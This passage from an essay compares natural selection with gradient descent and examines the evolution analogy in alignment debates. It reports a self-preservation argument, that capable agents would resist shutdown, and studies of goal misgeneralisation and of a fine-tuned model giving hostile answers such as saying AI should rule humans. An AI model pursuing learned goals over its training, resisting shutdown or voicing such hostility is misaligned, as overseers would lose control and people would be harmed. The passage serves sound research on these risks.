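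Butlin and colleagues explain why the human evidence doesn't settle the question either. Experiments on people compare conscious with unconscious processing in the same kind of living brain. Living cells or signals from a body could be necessary for experience, but the comparison wouldn't reveal this because they are present in both cases. Similarly, comparing lit and unlit lamps in one house would show that the switch makes a difference, but might not show that the lamps need mains power, because they all have it.

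Functionalists can fairly reply that human brains share countless features, any of which could be a hidden condition for consciousness, so a critic who picks living cells should explain what they contribute. But this only shifts the burden of proof and doesn't provide the missing evidence that a workspace is enough.

Claude's descriptions of its own experience don't show that it has any. When Gurnee and colleagues removed part of the J-space activity, Claude described its stream of consciousness in more detached and mechanical language. Its language changed in the same way when it described an imagined person opening a letter from someone they hadn't heard from in years. The J-space therefore helps the model write about experience, whether its own or someone else's, and a model could have learned to do that from human writing.

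## Natural selection and gradient descent

Most comparisons so far have been between a finished brain and a finished network. If the two were also formed in similar ways, that would be another reason to expect similar internals. Natural selection and gradient descent both build complicated systems through a great many small changes, and whether a change lasts depends mainly on its effect on one quantity, fitness or loss. If the two processes are similar enough, what biologists know about the products of selection might also hold for a trained network's internals.

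### Two equations for gradual change

Biologists predict how measurable traits such as leg length will evolve with an equation that Russell Lande developed in the 1970s:

Δz̄ = Gβ, where β = ∇ ln W̄

Here z̄ lists the population's average for each trait, and Δz̄ is the change after one generation. W̄ is mean fitness, roughly the average number of surviving offspring. The review *Rapid evolution of quantitative traits* defines the selection gradient β as the slope of log mean fitness with respect to the trait averages. The matrix G describes the variation that offspring inherit. *Linking quantitative genetics with community-level performance*, a paper on plant breeding, puts each trait's genetic variance on the diagonal of G and the covariance of each pair of traits off the diagonal.

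Grimmer (2026), in *Direct From Darwin*, calls Lande's equation "literally gradient ascent". The gradient descent update looks much the same:

Δw = −η∇L

The signs differ because selection raises fitness and training lowers the loss. The other difference is that η is a single number, while G treats each trait differently. Suppose two traits have genetic variances of 1 and 0.1 and no covariance, and the selection gradient is (0.2, 0.2). The response is

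Δz̄ = (1 × 0.2, 0.1 × 0.2) = (0.2, 0.02)

Suppose selection favours an increase in two traits equally, but a population has ten times as much heritable variance in the first as in the second. The first trait will change ten times as much. Gradient descent would move two weights with equal slopes by equal amounts. Some optimisers, such as Adam, give each weight its own step size, but they base it on recent gradients, not on variation among many networks.

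Covariance can even make a trait evolve in the wrong direction. If the variances are 1 and 2, the covariance is 1 and the selection gradient is (0.3, −0.1), then

Δz̄ = (1 × 0.3 − 1 × 0.1, 1 × 0.3 − 2 × 0.1) = (0.2, 0.1)

When selection favours an increase in one trait and a decrease in another, the second trait can still increase if the genes that raise the first tend to raise the second too. *Selection and the direction of phenotypic evolution* gives correlations with unmeasured traits as a reason populations often don't evolve as predicted.

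The same thing happens in a network when we track its features instead of its weights. Suppose one feature has activity a and another has activity a + b, where a and b are weights. The loss falls at a rate of 0.3 as the first feature rises, and at a rate of 0.1 as the second falls. With η = 1, gradient descent changes a by 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 and b by −0.1. The first feature therefore rises by 0.2 and the second by 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1, as the traits did. Shared weights have the same effect as genetic covariance, so both processes can produce changes that bring no benefit of their own.

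### Mutation and selection on a network's weights

Lande's equation describes the average of a large sexual population in which many genes each have a tiny effect. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2021), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, studied a much simpler kind of evolution, with a single network and no population. Their procedure repeats three steps:

1. Add a random number to every weight, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance σ².
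2. Calculate the change in the loss, ΔL.
3. Keep the mutation if the loss did not rise. If it rose, keep the mutation with probability exp(−kΔL), and otherwise undo it.

The constant k sets how strict selection is. Whitelam and colleagues prove that, for small mutations, the average change per step is

−(kσ²/2)∇L

which is gradient descent with a learning rate of kσ²/2, although the procedure never calculates a gradient.

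An example with one weight shows why. Suppose the loss rises by 1 for each unit increase in the weight, k is 10, and each mutation is equally likely to be +0.01 or −0.01. The procedure always keeps a mutation that lowers the weight, and keeps one that raises it with probability exp(−0.1), or about 0.905. The average change is 0.5 × (−0.01) + 0.5 × 0.905 × 0.01, or about −0.00048, close to the formula's −0.0005. If the slope doubles, the procedure keeps harmful mutations less often, and the average change roughly doubles.

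Whitelam and colleagues checked the result on small networks that learned a sine wave. The average of 1,000 runs of a 90-parameter network stayed close to gradient descent, as did the average of 100 runs of a 7,489-parameter network. The result holds for any architecture, but the loss has to be a fixed function of the weights, and the mutations have to be small enough that the loss changes almost linearly over each one. Larger mutations can still train a network, though by a different path. The result also doesn't extend to schemes in which networks exchange information or mutations change the wiring.

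Even under these conditions, a single run can deviate far from the average. In the one-weight example, moving the weight by 0.1 takes about 200 steps, over which the random part of the movement has a standard deviation of about 0.14. Only stricter selection reduces this noise. Halving the size of the mutations doesn't help, because the same move then takes 800 steps and accumulates just as much noise.

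This matters because Whitelam and colleagues conclude that the two methods produce the same networks. They started the runs in each comparison from identical weights, which helps keep the runs' weights close to one another. If runs settle on different solutions, the average of their weights may not be a solution. In the earlier network that multiplies its input by 6, the weights (√6, √6) and (−√6, −√6) both work, but their average is (0, 0), which always outputs zero.

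### What the equivalence is worth

Grimmer accepts the mathematics but considers the result useless to evolutionary biologists, because the rule for keeping mutations comes from statistical physics. He prefers 2023 work by Kucharavy and colleagues, which starts from a population genetics model and arrives at stochastic gradient descent in the limit.

A more general unification is the force-metric-bias law in Frank's *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025):

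Δθ = Mf + b + ξ

The force f is typically a gradient, the metric M rescales it as G or η does, b covers additions such as momentum, and ξ is noise. Natural selection, gradient descent and Bayesian updating all fit this law. Grimmer objects that the law splits algorithms into parts without showing which evolutionary process, if any, would carry them out. His own proof shows that stochastic gradient descent and several other optimisers faithfully simulate asexual populations with continuous genotypes if a specific kind of noise is added to represent genetic drift, the random change in a population's make-up. Adam also needs a change to its momentum term. Engineers don't normally add that noise, so the proof doesn't show that ordinary training is an instance of evolution.

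We also have reason to find all such results unsurprising, because any smooth loss is nearly a sloping plane over a small enough distance. The only special direction on a plane is straight down the slope, so any method that tries small changes evenly in all directions and favours improvements will move that way on average. The equivalence is therefore due more to the small steps than to anything specific to evolution.

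The noise differs as well. Training usually estimates the gradient from a small batch of examples, so the noise depends on the data. Suppose texts about Paris push two weights up and all other texts push both down, and the pushes cancel over the whole dataset. A batch with too many texts about Paris raises both weights together, whereas random mutations would move them independently.

Findings about evolution can carry over to gradient descent if they follow from small improvements and noise alone. In experiments with digital organisms, high mutation rates favoured types that tolerate mutation over fitter but more fragile ones, a result called the survival of the flattest. If a fragile type has 10 offspring and mutations ruin 60 percent of them, 4 survive. If a robust type has 8 offspring and loses 10 percent, about 7 survive. According to Grimmer, Kucharavy and colleagues compare this with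 flat minima in training, which are regions where small changes to the weights hardly affect the loss. The comparison has a stated mechanism, and researchers can test it by perturbing a network's weights.

### Differences that affect the internals

The equivalences that concern a single network or an asexual population leave out recombination. In a sexual species, recombination puts each gene alongside different genes every generation, so a gene that helps only in one rare combination rarely spreads. A weight is always combined with the same other weights, so it can end up being useful only alongside them. Dropout turns off random units during training, which forces each unit to work with a changing set of others, and its inventors compared it to sexual reproduction for this reason. Findings about how recombination affects genes are therefore more likely to transfer to networks trained with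 dropout than to the many language models trained without it.

Genes spread by being copied, and some do so at the organism's expense. In mice, a group of genes called the t haplotype damages sperm that don't carry it, so a male with one copy passes it on to far more than half of his offspring. Weights don't copy themselves, so gradient descent has no direct counterpart to this.

The genome guides how a brain develops and learns rather than specifying its connections one by one. *Direct-fit to nature* (Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein, 2020) puts the number of adjustable synapses in a human brain at over 100 trillion. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, or 6 billion bits, which is about one bit for every 17,000 synapses. Pope (2023) points out in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that the animals of one generation together take billions of learning steps, but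 what they learned is lost when they die. Selection only slightly shifts the balance of traits in the next generation.

In an answer to CuriousApe11's forum question *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent* (2023), Steven Byrnes argues that evolution mostly designs the algorithm an animal uses to learn. He notes that others, such as the psychologist Steven Pinker, consider learning within a lifetime less important. If Byrnes is right, gradient descent is more like an animal's learning than like natural selection, which is more like the engineers' choice of architecture and training objective. A circuit that forms in a brain before any experience would then be a reason to try a certain architecture, but little reason to expect the same circuit in trained weights.

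The two processes also get different amounts of information from each step. A step of Whitelam's procedure determines only whether to keep a mutation, while gradient descent calculates a slope for every weight. With 7,489 parameters, a random mutation typically has about 1 percent of its length in the direction of the gradient, and with a billion parameters it has about 0.003 percent. Selection in a real population acts on many genes at once, but chance outweighs tiny advantages. In a population of 10,000, an advantage of one in a million makes almost no difference to whether a mutation spreads. Gradient descent can accumulate equally small improvements in every weight, although noise from the batches hides some of them. We might therefore expect networks to spread a computation over many tiny contributions more often than genomes do.

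Finally, an organism's fitness depends on other organisms, which are also evolving. Parents who have children of the scarcer sex tend to have more grandchildren, so neither sex takes over. Pretraining on a fixed collection of text has no such feedback. In self-play, each improvement in a player changes the opponent it has to beat, so biological findings about arms races are more relevant there.

### Adaptations and by-products

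Even in biology, a long history of selection doesn't mean that every part is there because it was useful. In 1979, Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin compared organisms to St Mark's in Venice, where a dome rests on rounded arches. Putting a dome on such arches always leaves tapering triangular spaces between them, which they called spandrels. The mosaics in St Mark's fit these spaces so well that the spaces can look as if they were planned for the mosaics. Gould and Lewontin accused biologists of dividing organisms into traits and inventing a use for each, then another when the first proved wrong. The human chin, for example, may be a result of how two parts of the jaw grow and have no function of its own.

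The biologist Ernst Mayr replied in 1983 that biologists can't prove that a trait arose by chance, so they should try explanations by selection first. That order is sensible, but the first plausible explanation may still be wrong.

Naomi Saphra made a similar criticism of interpretability research in her 2023 essay *Interpretability Creationism*. Europeans once thought that a small bird raising a cuckoo chick was being hospitable, and only the evolutionary history of cuckoos made it clear that the bird was being tricked. Saphra argues that researchers who study only finished networks can make the same kind of mistake by assuming that a structure they find must serve the network's present behaviour.

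The charge covers two separate questions. Researchers can silence a structure to find out whether the finished network uses it, without knowing the structure's history. To learn why the structure formed, they have to look at training. In the example with weights a and b, someone who saw only the finished network might conclude that the second feature grew because it was useful, even though its growth raised the loss.

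### Experiments during training

Silencing class-selective units in a trained network often has little effect on overall accuracy. In 2023, Omkar Ranadive and colleagues tracked these units while training ResNet-50, an image classifier. Class selectivity rose sharply in the first few passes through the training images, then fell, though not to zero. Silencing selective units during this early phase reduced accuracy considerably. Penalising selectivity early in training also harmed the final network, while penalising it later made little difference. The researchers call the remaining selective units vestigial, like organs that were useful to an ancestor.

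Early selectivity matters in some networks, but we can't assume that it does in all. In 2020, Leavitt and Morcos penalized selectivity throughout training, so their networks learned largely without the early selectivity that ResNet-50 seemed to need. One network improved, and another lost only about 2 percentage points of accuracy when they removed nearly all of its selectivity. These networks were smaller than ResNet-50 and trained on fewer images, which may explain the difference.

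"Vestigial" may also be the wrong word for units that a single network needs early in training but not later. They are more like the notochord than like an organ inherited from a distant ancestor. The notochord, a rod that helps to organise a vertebrate embryo, largely disappears before adulthood, but the animal could not have developed without it. *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning* also suggests that studying a network over the course of training is like developmental anatomy, although its other entries compare training to evolution. The choice of analogy matters because selection has already refined the plan that an embryo follows, but no earlier generation of networks has refined the route that gradient descent takes.

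Angelica Chen, Saphra and colleagues studied a structure that language models continue to need. In BERT, some attention heads specialise in particular grammatical relations, such as the one between a verb and its object. Chen and colleagues reported in 2023 that this specialisation appears abruptly during training, along with a steep drop in the loss, and that grammatical ability improves soon afterwards. When they added a penalty that suppressed the specialisation, the model failed to develop normal grammatical ability. But suppressing the specialisation only briefly, early in training, produced a better final model. They concluded that the specialised heads compete with other useful structure while the model is learning. Studying only the finished model would have shown that the heads were useful, but not that their early growth made the model worse.

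Olah's note describes how such competition might work. If two circuits provide similar information, the better one gradually reduces the gradient the other receives. Suppose the circuits contribute a and b to an output that should be 1, and the loss is (1 − a − b)²/2. Gradient descent then pushes b up with strength 1 − a − b. If a grows from 0 to 0.9 while b stays at 0, that push falls from 1 to 0.1. Olah compares the circuits to species competing for a niche, but a weight that gets no gradient keeps its value instead of dying out like a species without food. Remnants of the losing circuit can therefore survive unless training also penalises large weights or puts the units to another use.

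Newer work suggests that competing circuits can also help each other. In 2025, Aaditya Singh and colleagues trained small transformers to label images, which they could do by using examples in the prompt or by recalling labels stored in their weights. The ability to use the examples appeared and then gave way to a hybrid strategy, in which the network recalled a label from its weights but relied on that label also being in the prompt. The two strategies shared some components, and the early one could not emerge quickly unless the later one was slowly developing. A component in the finished network may therefore have formed while serving two strategies, only one of which remains.

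These experiments support Saphra's argument that the history of training can reveal causes that can't be seen in the finished network. The idea of what to look for came from evolutionary biology, but the evidence comes from the networks.

### Fitting without simple rules

Hasson and colleagues draw a more radical conclusion from the comparison with evolution. They argue that natural selection, brains and artificial networks all fit their surroundings directly, by adjusting a great many parameters to a great many cases without finding the simple rules behind those cases, and that people then mistake the result for elegant design.

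They illustrate this with a network of about 900 units that learned a sine wave from 10,000 points between −5 and 5. It predicted new points in that range almost perfectly but failed outside it, where the true rule still works. The same network, trained on an arbitrary curve that follows no simple formula, fitted that curve just as well. In their view, the network never had the rule for a sine wave, and any sign of one inside it would be a by-product of the data. This argument applies Gould and Lewontin's criticism of biologists to the search for readable mechanisms.

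Hasson and colleagues' account explains some features of much larger networks. They describe a face-recognition network that turns an image's 145,200 pixel values into 128 numbers representing the person's identity. An orderly arrangement in those 128 numbers may come from how faces vary in the world, since almost any network that separated the same faces well would have to reflect that variation. Hasson and colleagues therefore warn against treating the arrangement as a property of the network itself. By the same reasoning, a similar arrangement in the brain could come from the faces people see.

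But a process without a plan can still build parts that people can understand. Natural selection produced the heart without a theory of pumping, yet anatomists can explain what each valve does. The parts of a neural network can also be understandable when its whole task has no simple rule. There may be no short rule for recognising dogs in photographs, but Olah and colleagues described how InceptionV1 combines left-facing and right-facing heads.

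Some trained networks contain something close to a rule. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues reported on a small transformer that had learned to add numbers modulo 113, as on a clock with 113 hours. It first memorised the training examples, then gradually developed a method that represents each number as angles around circles and combines the angles with trigonometric identities. As training continued, the memorised answers faded and the network became accurate on pairs outside its training data. The penalty on large weights appears to have been important, since one general method can need smaller weights than thousands of stored answers.

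The clock task has an exact rule that covers every case, but few tasks outside mathematics have one. Researchers should therefore expect to find a compact method more often where the task has one and training favors it. Elsewhere they may find interpretable parts that work only within the range of the training data. A mechanism that looks like a general rule needs testing on inputs outside that range, because a rule and a good local fit give the same answers inside it.

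## From human evolution to the goals a network learns

The comparison between natural selection and training is best known for its use in forecasts about AI, where it supports an argument about what a network will pursue:

1. Natural selection optimised humans for reproductive fitness.
2. Humans nevertheless acquired other goals.
3. Training resembles natural selection in the relevant way.
4. Therefore, a trained network may have goals other than its training objective.

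The conclusion is about the network's internals as well as its behaviour, because two networks can behave identically throughout training and still learn different goals.

### From red doors to the sharp left turn

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) introduced the usual terms for this argument in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but isn't an optimiser, because the person who designed it did the searching. Gradient descent is an optimiser, and it may produce a network that is also an optimiser, such as one that runs a planning algorithm. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimiser and its goal the mesa-objective. Programmers specify the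 training objective but not the mesa-objective, which the network learns during training.

Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. The goals "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward in every training maze, but they lead to different places in a new maze with a blue door and a red object elsewhere. An agent that heads for the red object still finds its way competently, but to the wrong thing. They call this pseudo-alignment.

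If 2 in every 100 training mazes had a blue door and a red object elsewhere, an agent that always reached something red would earn 98 points and one that always reached a door would earn 100. Training would then slightly favour doors. When both goals earn 100, the reward favours neither, and which one the network learns depends on other factors, such as whether colour is easier for it to detect than shape.

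Hubinger and colleagues use evolution to illustrate the same gap. Most organisms, such as plants, pursue no goals and just follow responses that selection has favoured. Humans make plans, and some plan not to have children. In a footnote, the researchers say the analogy is unlikely to survive intense scrutiny, and they offer it as an illustration and "to some extent, an existence proof".

Nate Soares (2022) relies more on the analogy in *A central AI alignment problem*. Early humans had no concept of genetic fitness. They ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good. When their descendants became able to reason about genetic fitness, they didn't adopt it as their goal, and they invented condoms, which let them have sex without reproducing. Soares expects a similar change in AI systems, the "sharp left turn", in which their abilities suddenly extend far beyond their training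 but their good behaviour does not.

He argues that this happens because many different tasks teach the same lessons about accurate thinking, so capable systems will converge on those lessons, but nothing comparable pulls their goals towards the ones their designers intended. In the maze, an agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things both benefit from an accurate map, and walking into a wall corrects either agent's map, but nothing there corrects a preference for red. Soares adds that almost any goal gives a capable agent a reason to avoid being shut down, which would work against any training to accept shutdown.

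Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky made the argument to a general audience in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The human taste for sweetness evolved when sweet foods supplied energy, but people now manufacture sucralose, which is sweet and supplies almost none. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that training will give an AI complicated drives that nobody can predict from the training objective. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Joe Carlsmith criticises one of the book's central arguments. He thinks an AI with quite alien motivations could still be safe if it followed instructions in the situations that matter. On his view, even if learned goals differ from the training objective, catastrophe does not necessarily follow.

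### Is fitness a target or a measure?

In *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, Kaj Sotala (2023) rejects a seemingly uncontroversial part of the argument, the claim that selection optimised humans for fitness. He imagines a breeder who wants light-coloured moths and picks out the ones that look light. In his example, 90 percent of the copies of a gene for lightness are in moths that get to breed, compared with 65 percent of the copies of the alternative gene for darkness, so the light gene has higher fitness. But the breeder was optimising for lightness, and the difference in fitness only measures how strong the selection was.

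Sotala argues that evolution selects for a changing series of traits, so we have no reason to expect it to produce minds that pursue fitness. In England, birds ate the more visible moths, which favoured light moths until factory soot blackened the cities, then dark ones, then light ones again when the air became cleaner. Sotala also describes bacteria that make a toxin and its antidote. Making the toxin helps while other bacteria are vulnerable, but once all the survivors have the antidote, selection favours those that stop making the toxin, and then those that stop making the antidote too. Developers, by contrast, can keep one criterion fixed throughout training, so their systems should be more likely to pursue what training selected for.

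Philosophers of biology have defended similar views of fitness. *Concepts of fitness and selection* argues that fitness can be understood as a measure of the intensity of selection under each of four major definitions. Jeler explains in *Trait-centered vs. fitness-centered definitions of natural selection* that definitions of selection based on differences in fitness have coexisted for decades with definitions based on a trait's causal role.

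Unlike the birds, though, Sotala's breeder first decides to favour light moths, and this decision gives them higher fitness. In the wild, a colour is favoured because it helps moths survive and reproduce in that place, and this remains the reason even when soot changes which colour is favoured. Similarly, the reward for winning stays the same while a network learns Go by playing against copies of itself, but the network may be rewarded for a simple trap early in training and punished for the same trap later, when its opponent has learned to avoid it.

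The argument doesn't depend on whether we call fitness the target. It needs only the weaker premise that selection favoured certain human drives because of their effects on reproduction. If the drives persist when those effects change, people will do things that selection would not have favoured.

### Have people stopped doing what selection favoured?

Sotala also thinks contraception is a poor example of humans departing from what selection favoured. People limited the size of their families long before modern contraception, including by infanticide. Foragers, for whom children are more of a burden, have smaller families than farmers, for whom children are an asset. Sotala infers that humans have always weighed children against other things they want. Humans also still care for their children and feel sexual jealousy, as we would expect from selection.

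*Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (Cannell, 2023) goes further and treats humans as a case where alignment succeeded. There are about 8 billion people and fewer than half a million chimpanzees, which seems to support this view.

But a large population shows only that human goals have led to high fitness so far, not that people pursue fitness. The agent that seeks red things also gets a perfect score as long as every door is red. A better test is how people act when pursuing fitness would require different behavior than pursuing other goals. People in many rich countries can afford more children than their ancestors could, but have too few to replace themselves. Men who wanted above all to spread their genes would compete fiercely to donate sperm, and few men do.

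So people have largely kept their old drives, but those drives now affect reproduction differently. This supports the claim that a goal acquired in one environment can have unintended effects in another. It gives much less support to the stronger claim that a system's behaviour will become unrecognisable, because most people still want children and work hard to raise them.

### Three ways to pair evolution with training

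The claim that training resembles selection depends on what we pair with what. People on different sides of the debate often have different pairings in mind:

| Pairing | Counterpart of natural selection | Counterpart of a human lifetime | Goals that may differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training as evolution | training | planning and learning by the finished network | the training objective and the network's learned goal |
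| Training as a lifetime | developers' choice of architecture, data and objective | training | the developers' intention and what the network comes to value |
| Context as a lifetime | training | learning from the current prompt | the training objective and what the model pursues in one conversation |

Hubinger and colleagues, like Soares, compare training to evolution. Pope prefers to compare it to learning within a lifetime. He points out that evolution produced innate reward circuitry, which responds to such things as sweetness, and that the brain learns from those rewards rather than from fitness. To repeat this arrangement, developers would have to build a learner whose own objective left out everything they cared about.

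Pope also argues that a child born in a city today and one born 50,000 years ago are like two training runs on different data, not one trained network moved to a new environment. The modern child learns from city life, which the earlier child never experienced, so we should expect them to turn out differently.

This is a good account of how people come to have particular desires, such as wanting a sports car, that they weren't born with. But the reward circuitry has changed much less than people's surroundings. It evolved when sweet things contained energy, and some sweet things now don't. This part of the human case still resembles the red doors, because something that worked in one environment has unintended effects in another.

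Comparing training to learning within a lifetime also leaves a gap between the training objective and the learned goals. People don't simply pursue the reward signal in their brains. Many avoid drugs they know would be intensely pleasurable, and they care about particular friends and projects for their own sake. Still, most of these goals are closely connected to things that were once rewarding, so this comparison suggests a smaller gap than the one between fitness and human values. Pope thinks learning within a lifetime is only somewhat informative about AI, though more so than evolution.

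In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn* (2023), Zvi Mowshowitz is not reassured by Pope's pairing of the learner and its data. He argues that if only those two things matter, what an AI is aligned to will depend heavily on the details of its training, which developers will keep changing as they build more capable systems.

The forum discussion *Does evolution ~= AI have predictive power apart from doom?* compares a model's context to a lifetime, in a list of parallels it calls "tenuous". A language model can pick up a new task from its prompt, much as an animal with an evolved brain can learn during its life. What the model learns this way disappears when the conversation ends unless someone saves it, as most of what an animal learns disappears when it dies.

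Others in the discussion argue that the brain is a better comparison than evolution. One participant mentions network designs inspired by the brain, such as convolutional networks, and knows of none inspired by evolution, although dropout is arguably an example. They also point out that a mutation can alter a brain that then computes for millions of sequential steps, while gradient descent has to find solutions that work in a fairly short series of layers. The fact that evolution produced elaborate planners is therefore a weak reason to expect one inside a single pass through a network. The limit on sequential steps matters less for a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning, because each new word can build on the ones before it.

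The best pairing depends on the purpose. For an inference about goals, it is the one that shares the cause of the human mismatch. Part of that cause is that selection acted on what our ancestors did, not on why they did it, and training on outputs has the same limitation. Another part is that our ancestors had no concept of fitness, so selection could not have favoured wanting it. A language model, however, learns a great deal from people's writing about what they want before developers train it with rewards. By Bartha's test for analogies, this is a critical difference, but it isn't entirely reassuring, because the same writing describes tests and the people who mark them. A model could therefore learn to pursue a high mark instead of what the test was meant to measure.

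### The claim about sudden gains in capability

Soares's forecast combines a claim about goals with a claim about capabilities, and either could be true without the other. The agent that seeks red things has the wrong goal but had no sudden gain in ability. A system could also suddenly become much more capable and keep the goals its designers intended.

Pope's best-known objection is to the claim about capabilities. He argues that humans, unlike most animals, can pass some of what they learn to later generations through culture. If a brain makes two updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a generation of 20 years. Even if only one ten-thousandth of what people learn survives them, culture advances roughly 100,000 times as fast as genetic evolution. The estimate assumes that one update to a brain is worth at least as much as one generation of selection, which is hard to check, but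 culture would still be faster even if the estimate were considerably off.

On this account, the human jump happened because almost everything brains learned had been lost until culture began to preserve it. AI developers lose far less, because they put most of their computing power into training a single large model rather than training billions of small ones and deleting them. Pope concludes that we shouldn't use evolution to forecast a sudden jump in AI, since the known cause of the human jump doesn't apply there.

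However, culture can't be the whole explanation. Young chimpanzees learn to crack nuts by watching their elders, and many other animals pass on learned behaviour, but none has built a civilisation. Something else must have allowed human culture to accumulate, perhaps language or more exact imitation. If a modest change in the brain made the difference, AI systems might have a threshold of their own, even though they don't waste learning the way evolution did.

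Mowshowitz thinks Pope makes the conditions for a jump too demanding. In his view, it shouldn't matter whether developers create an inner learner deliberately, or whether it gets billions of times more computation than the process that produced it. He also points out that Pope describes two ways AI could advance quickly, by doing AI research and by gathering its own training data. Mowshowitz finds both very similar to human culture, in which people work out how to teach one another and prepare material for their children to learn from.

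His most general objection is that we would surely be less worried about AI if human abilities had grown gradually over millions of years and people had turned out to care mostly about their genetic fitness. What we actually observe must therefore be some evidence for worrying more.

Pope replies that evolution and AI development have different causal graphs, meaning that their causes are connected differently, so the same cause can have different effects in each. For example, more optimisation leads to more progress in both. This predicts that the current trend in AI development will continue, but it predicts a sudden jump in human evolution, because culture abruptly and vastly increased the amount of effective optimisation. Pope adds that culture made this jump almost certain whether or not there is a general tendency towards such jumps, so the jump is no evidence of one.

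On capabilities, Mowshowitz and Pope can each be partly right. Suppose the human jump had a 99 percent chance of happening if jumps are a general tendency and a 90 percent chance if they aren't. Observing the jump multiplies the odds of a general tendency by 0.99/0.90, or 1.1. Observing no jump would have multiplied them by 0.01/0.10, or one tenth. With these numbers, the actual history is only weak evidence for a general tendency, as Pope argues, though a gradual history would have been strong evidence against one, as Mowshowitz argues. Their disagreement is about how likely the jump was without a general tendency. If animals with culture usually fail to make such a jump, as chimpanzees did, 90 percent may be too high. At 30 percent, the human jump would multiply the odds by 3.3.

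This calculation doesn't apply to learned goals. Even if culture fully explained why human abilities grew so quickly, we would still need a separate explanation of why people don't pursue fitness.

### Replacing evolution with a designer

Steven Byrnes rejects human evolution as a close comparison but keeps some of the worry. In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025), he replaces the evolutionary story with a fictional one in which an intelligent designer shapes early humans. The designer wants people to value genetic fitness and can choose their innate drives and childhood environment. This is closer to AI development because developers, unlike natural selection, have intentions and can look ahead.

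Byrnes finds the comparison both reassuring and concerning. A designer could notice, for example, that a taste for sweetness would mislead people once they had artificial sweeteners, and could change the drive in time. But people would later invent things and form ideas that the designer had never tested them on. By then they might also be too numerous or too capable for the designer to correct.

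The story helps explain why some people think that capabilities generalise further than alignment while others think the reverse. Byrnes attributes part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how closely people will supervise an AI. A supervisor who checks what an agent does can correct its preference for red objects, much as a wall corrects a mistaken map. If the agent works and learns alone, the walls still correct its map, but nothing corrects its preference. Soares's asymmetry is therefore convincing for autonomous systems but much less so for supervised ones.

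Mowshowitz reports an earlier comment by Byrnes that language models could not yet learn autonomously, as humans and the game-playing program AlphaZero can, but that future ones probably would. Since 2023, developers have used reinforcement learning more, in which a model tries a task repeatedly and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. This makes language models somewhat more like the systems that worry Byrnes, although people still choose the tasks and the scoring.

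According to a comment on Soares's post, any solution to the alignment problem will exploit some difference between AI development and evolution, so we can't tell from the human example which proposed solutions will fail. The same point applies to Byrnes's story. Soares acknowledges that people can foresee these difficulties and adjust their training methods, which gives them a better chance than natural selection had. The analogy therefore can't replace examining the methods developers actually use.

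### One case does not give a frequency

An existence proof shows that something can happen. Humans are a counterexample to the claim that optimising a system for an objective always produces a system that pursues that objective. One counterexample is enough to refute the claim, however much humans differ from neural networks, because the claim covers every optimiser.

To say that such a mismatch is likely, we need to know its base rate, or how often it occurs in comparable cases. Evolution doesn't provide a useful base rate because, as far as we know, only humans have ever understood genetic fitness well enough that they could adopt it as a goal. Worms don't pursue fitness either, but they couldn't have, so counting them as additional failures would be misleading.

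The count also depends on how we describe the objective. Humans count as one failure if the objective was fitness, but as many successes if, as Sotala suggests, the objectives were parental care, a desire for food, sexual jealousy and many other traits. A frequency that changes this much with the wording, while the facts about people stay the same, is a poor basis for a forecast about networks.

The analogy with human evolution should still lead anyone who thought a mismatch was impossible, or nearly so, to take the possibility seriously. But it gives someone who already thought a mismatch might well happen little help in deciding whether the probability is 10 percent or 90 percent. To narrow that range, we need either evidence from networks or a reason to think that the causes of the human mismatch are also present in training.

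### Experiments on learned goals

Researchers have since produced this mismatch in networks, so we no longer need evidence from evolution to show that it can happen. In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues described agents trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agents still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but they usually ran past the coin and continued to the end of the level. Placing the coin at random in even a small share of the training levels made this failure much less common, as we would expect from the arithmetic of the red and blue doors.

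The agents' behaviour doesn't show what they represented internally. In 2023, Ulisse Mini and colleagues examined a network that had learned to steer a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese, which was always near the top right corner in training. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. Eleven of the network's channels, which are groups of units that apply the same detector across the whole maze, tracked the position of the cheese. Changing the activity in these channels often drew the mouse towards a place the researchers chose. The network had something like a goal, but what it pursued depended on the maze, so it isn't well described as having one fixed objective.

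In 2025, Thomas Bush and colleagues found evidence of planning inside a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Nobody had programmed the agent to plan, although its recurrent architecture gave it several steps of computation before each move. Using simple classifiers, the researchers could read the agent's planned routes from its internal activity well before it carried them out, and changing this activity changed the routes. This is close to what Hubinger and colleagues meant by a learned optimiser. But the experiment concerns how the agent reaches a goal, and doesn't show that its goal differs from the training objective.

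Language models differ because they learn from human writing before anyone trains them to behave in a particular way. Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without warning the user. On a selected set of unrelated questions, the model then gave hostile or harmful answers about 20 percent of the time, saying for instance that AI should rule over humans. A model trained on the same code hardly ever did this when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class.

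The model seems to have generalised from what the code implied about the assistant who wrote it. Researchers at OpenAI later found sparse-autoencoder features that supported this interpretation, including one linked to disreputable characters in the original training text. Increasing that feature's activity made a model's answers more harmful, and reducing it made them less harmful. Natural selection didn't act on a system that had already learned a range of human characters, so the evolutionary case gave us no reason to expect this kind of generalisation.

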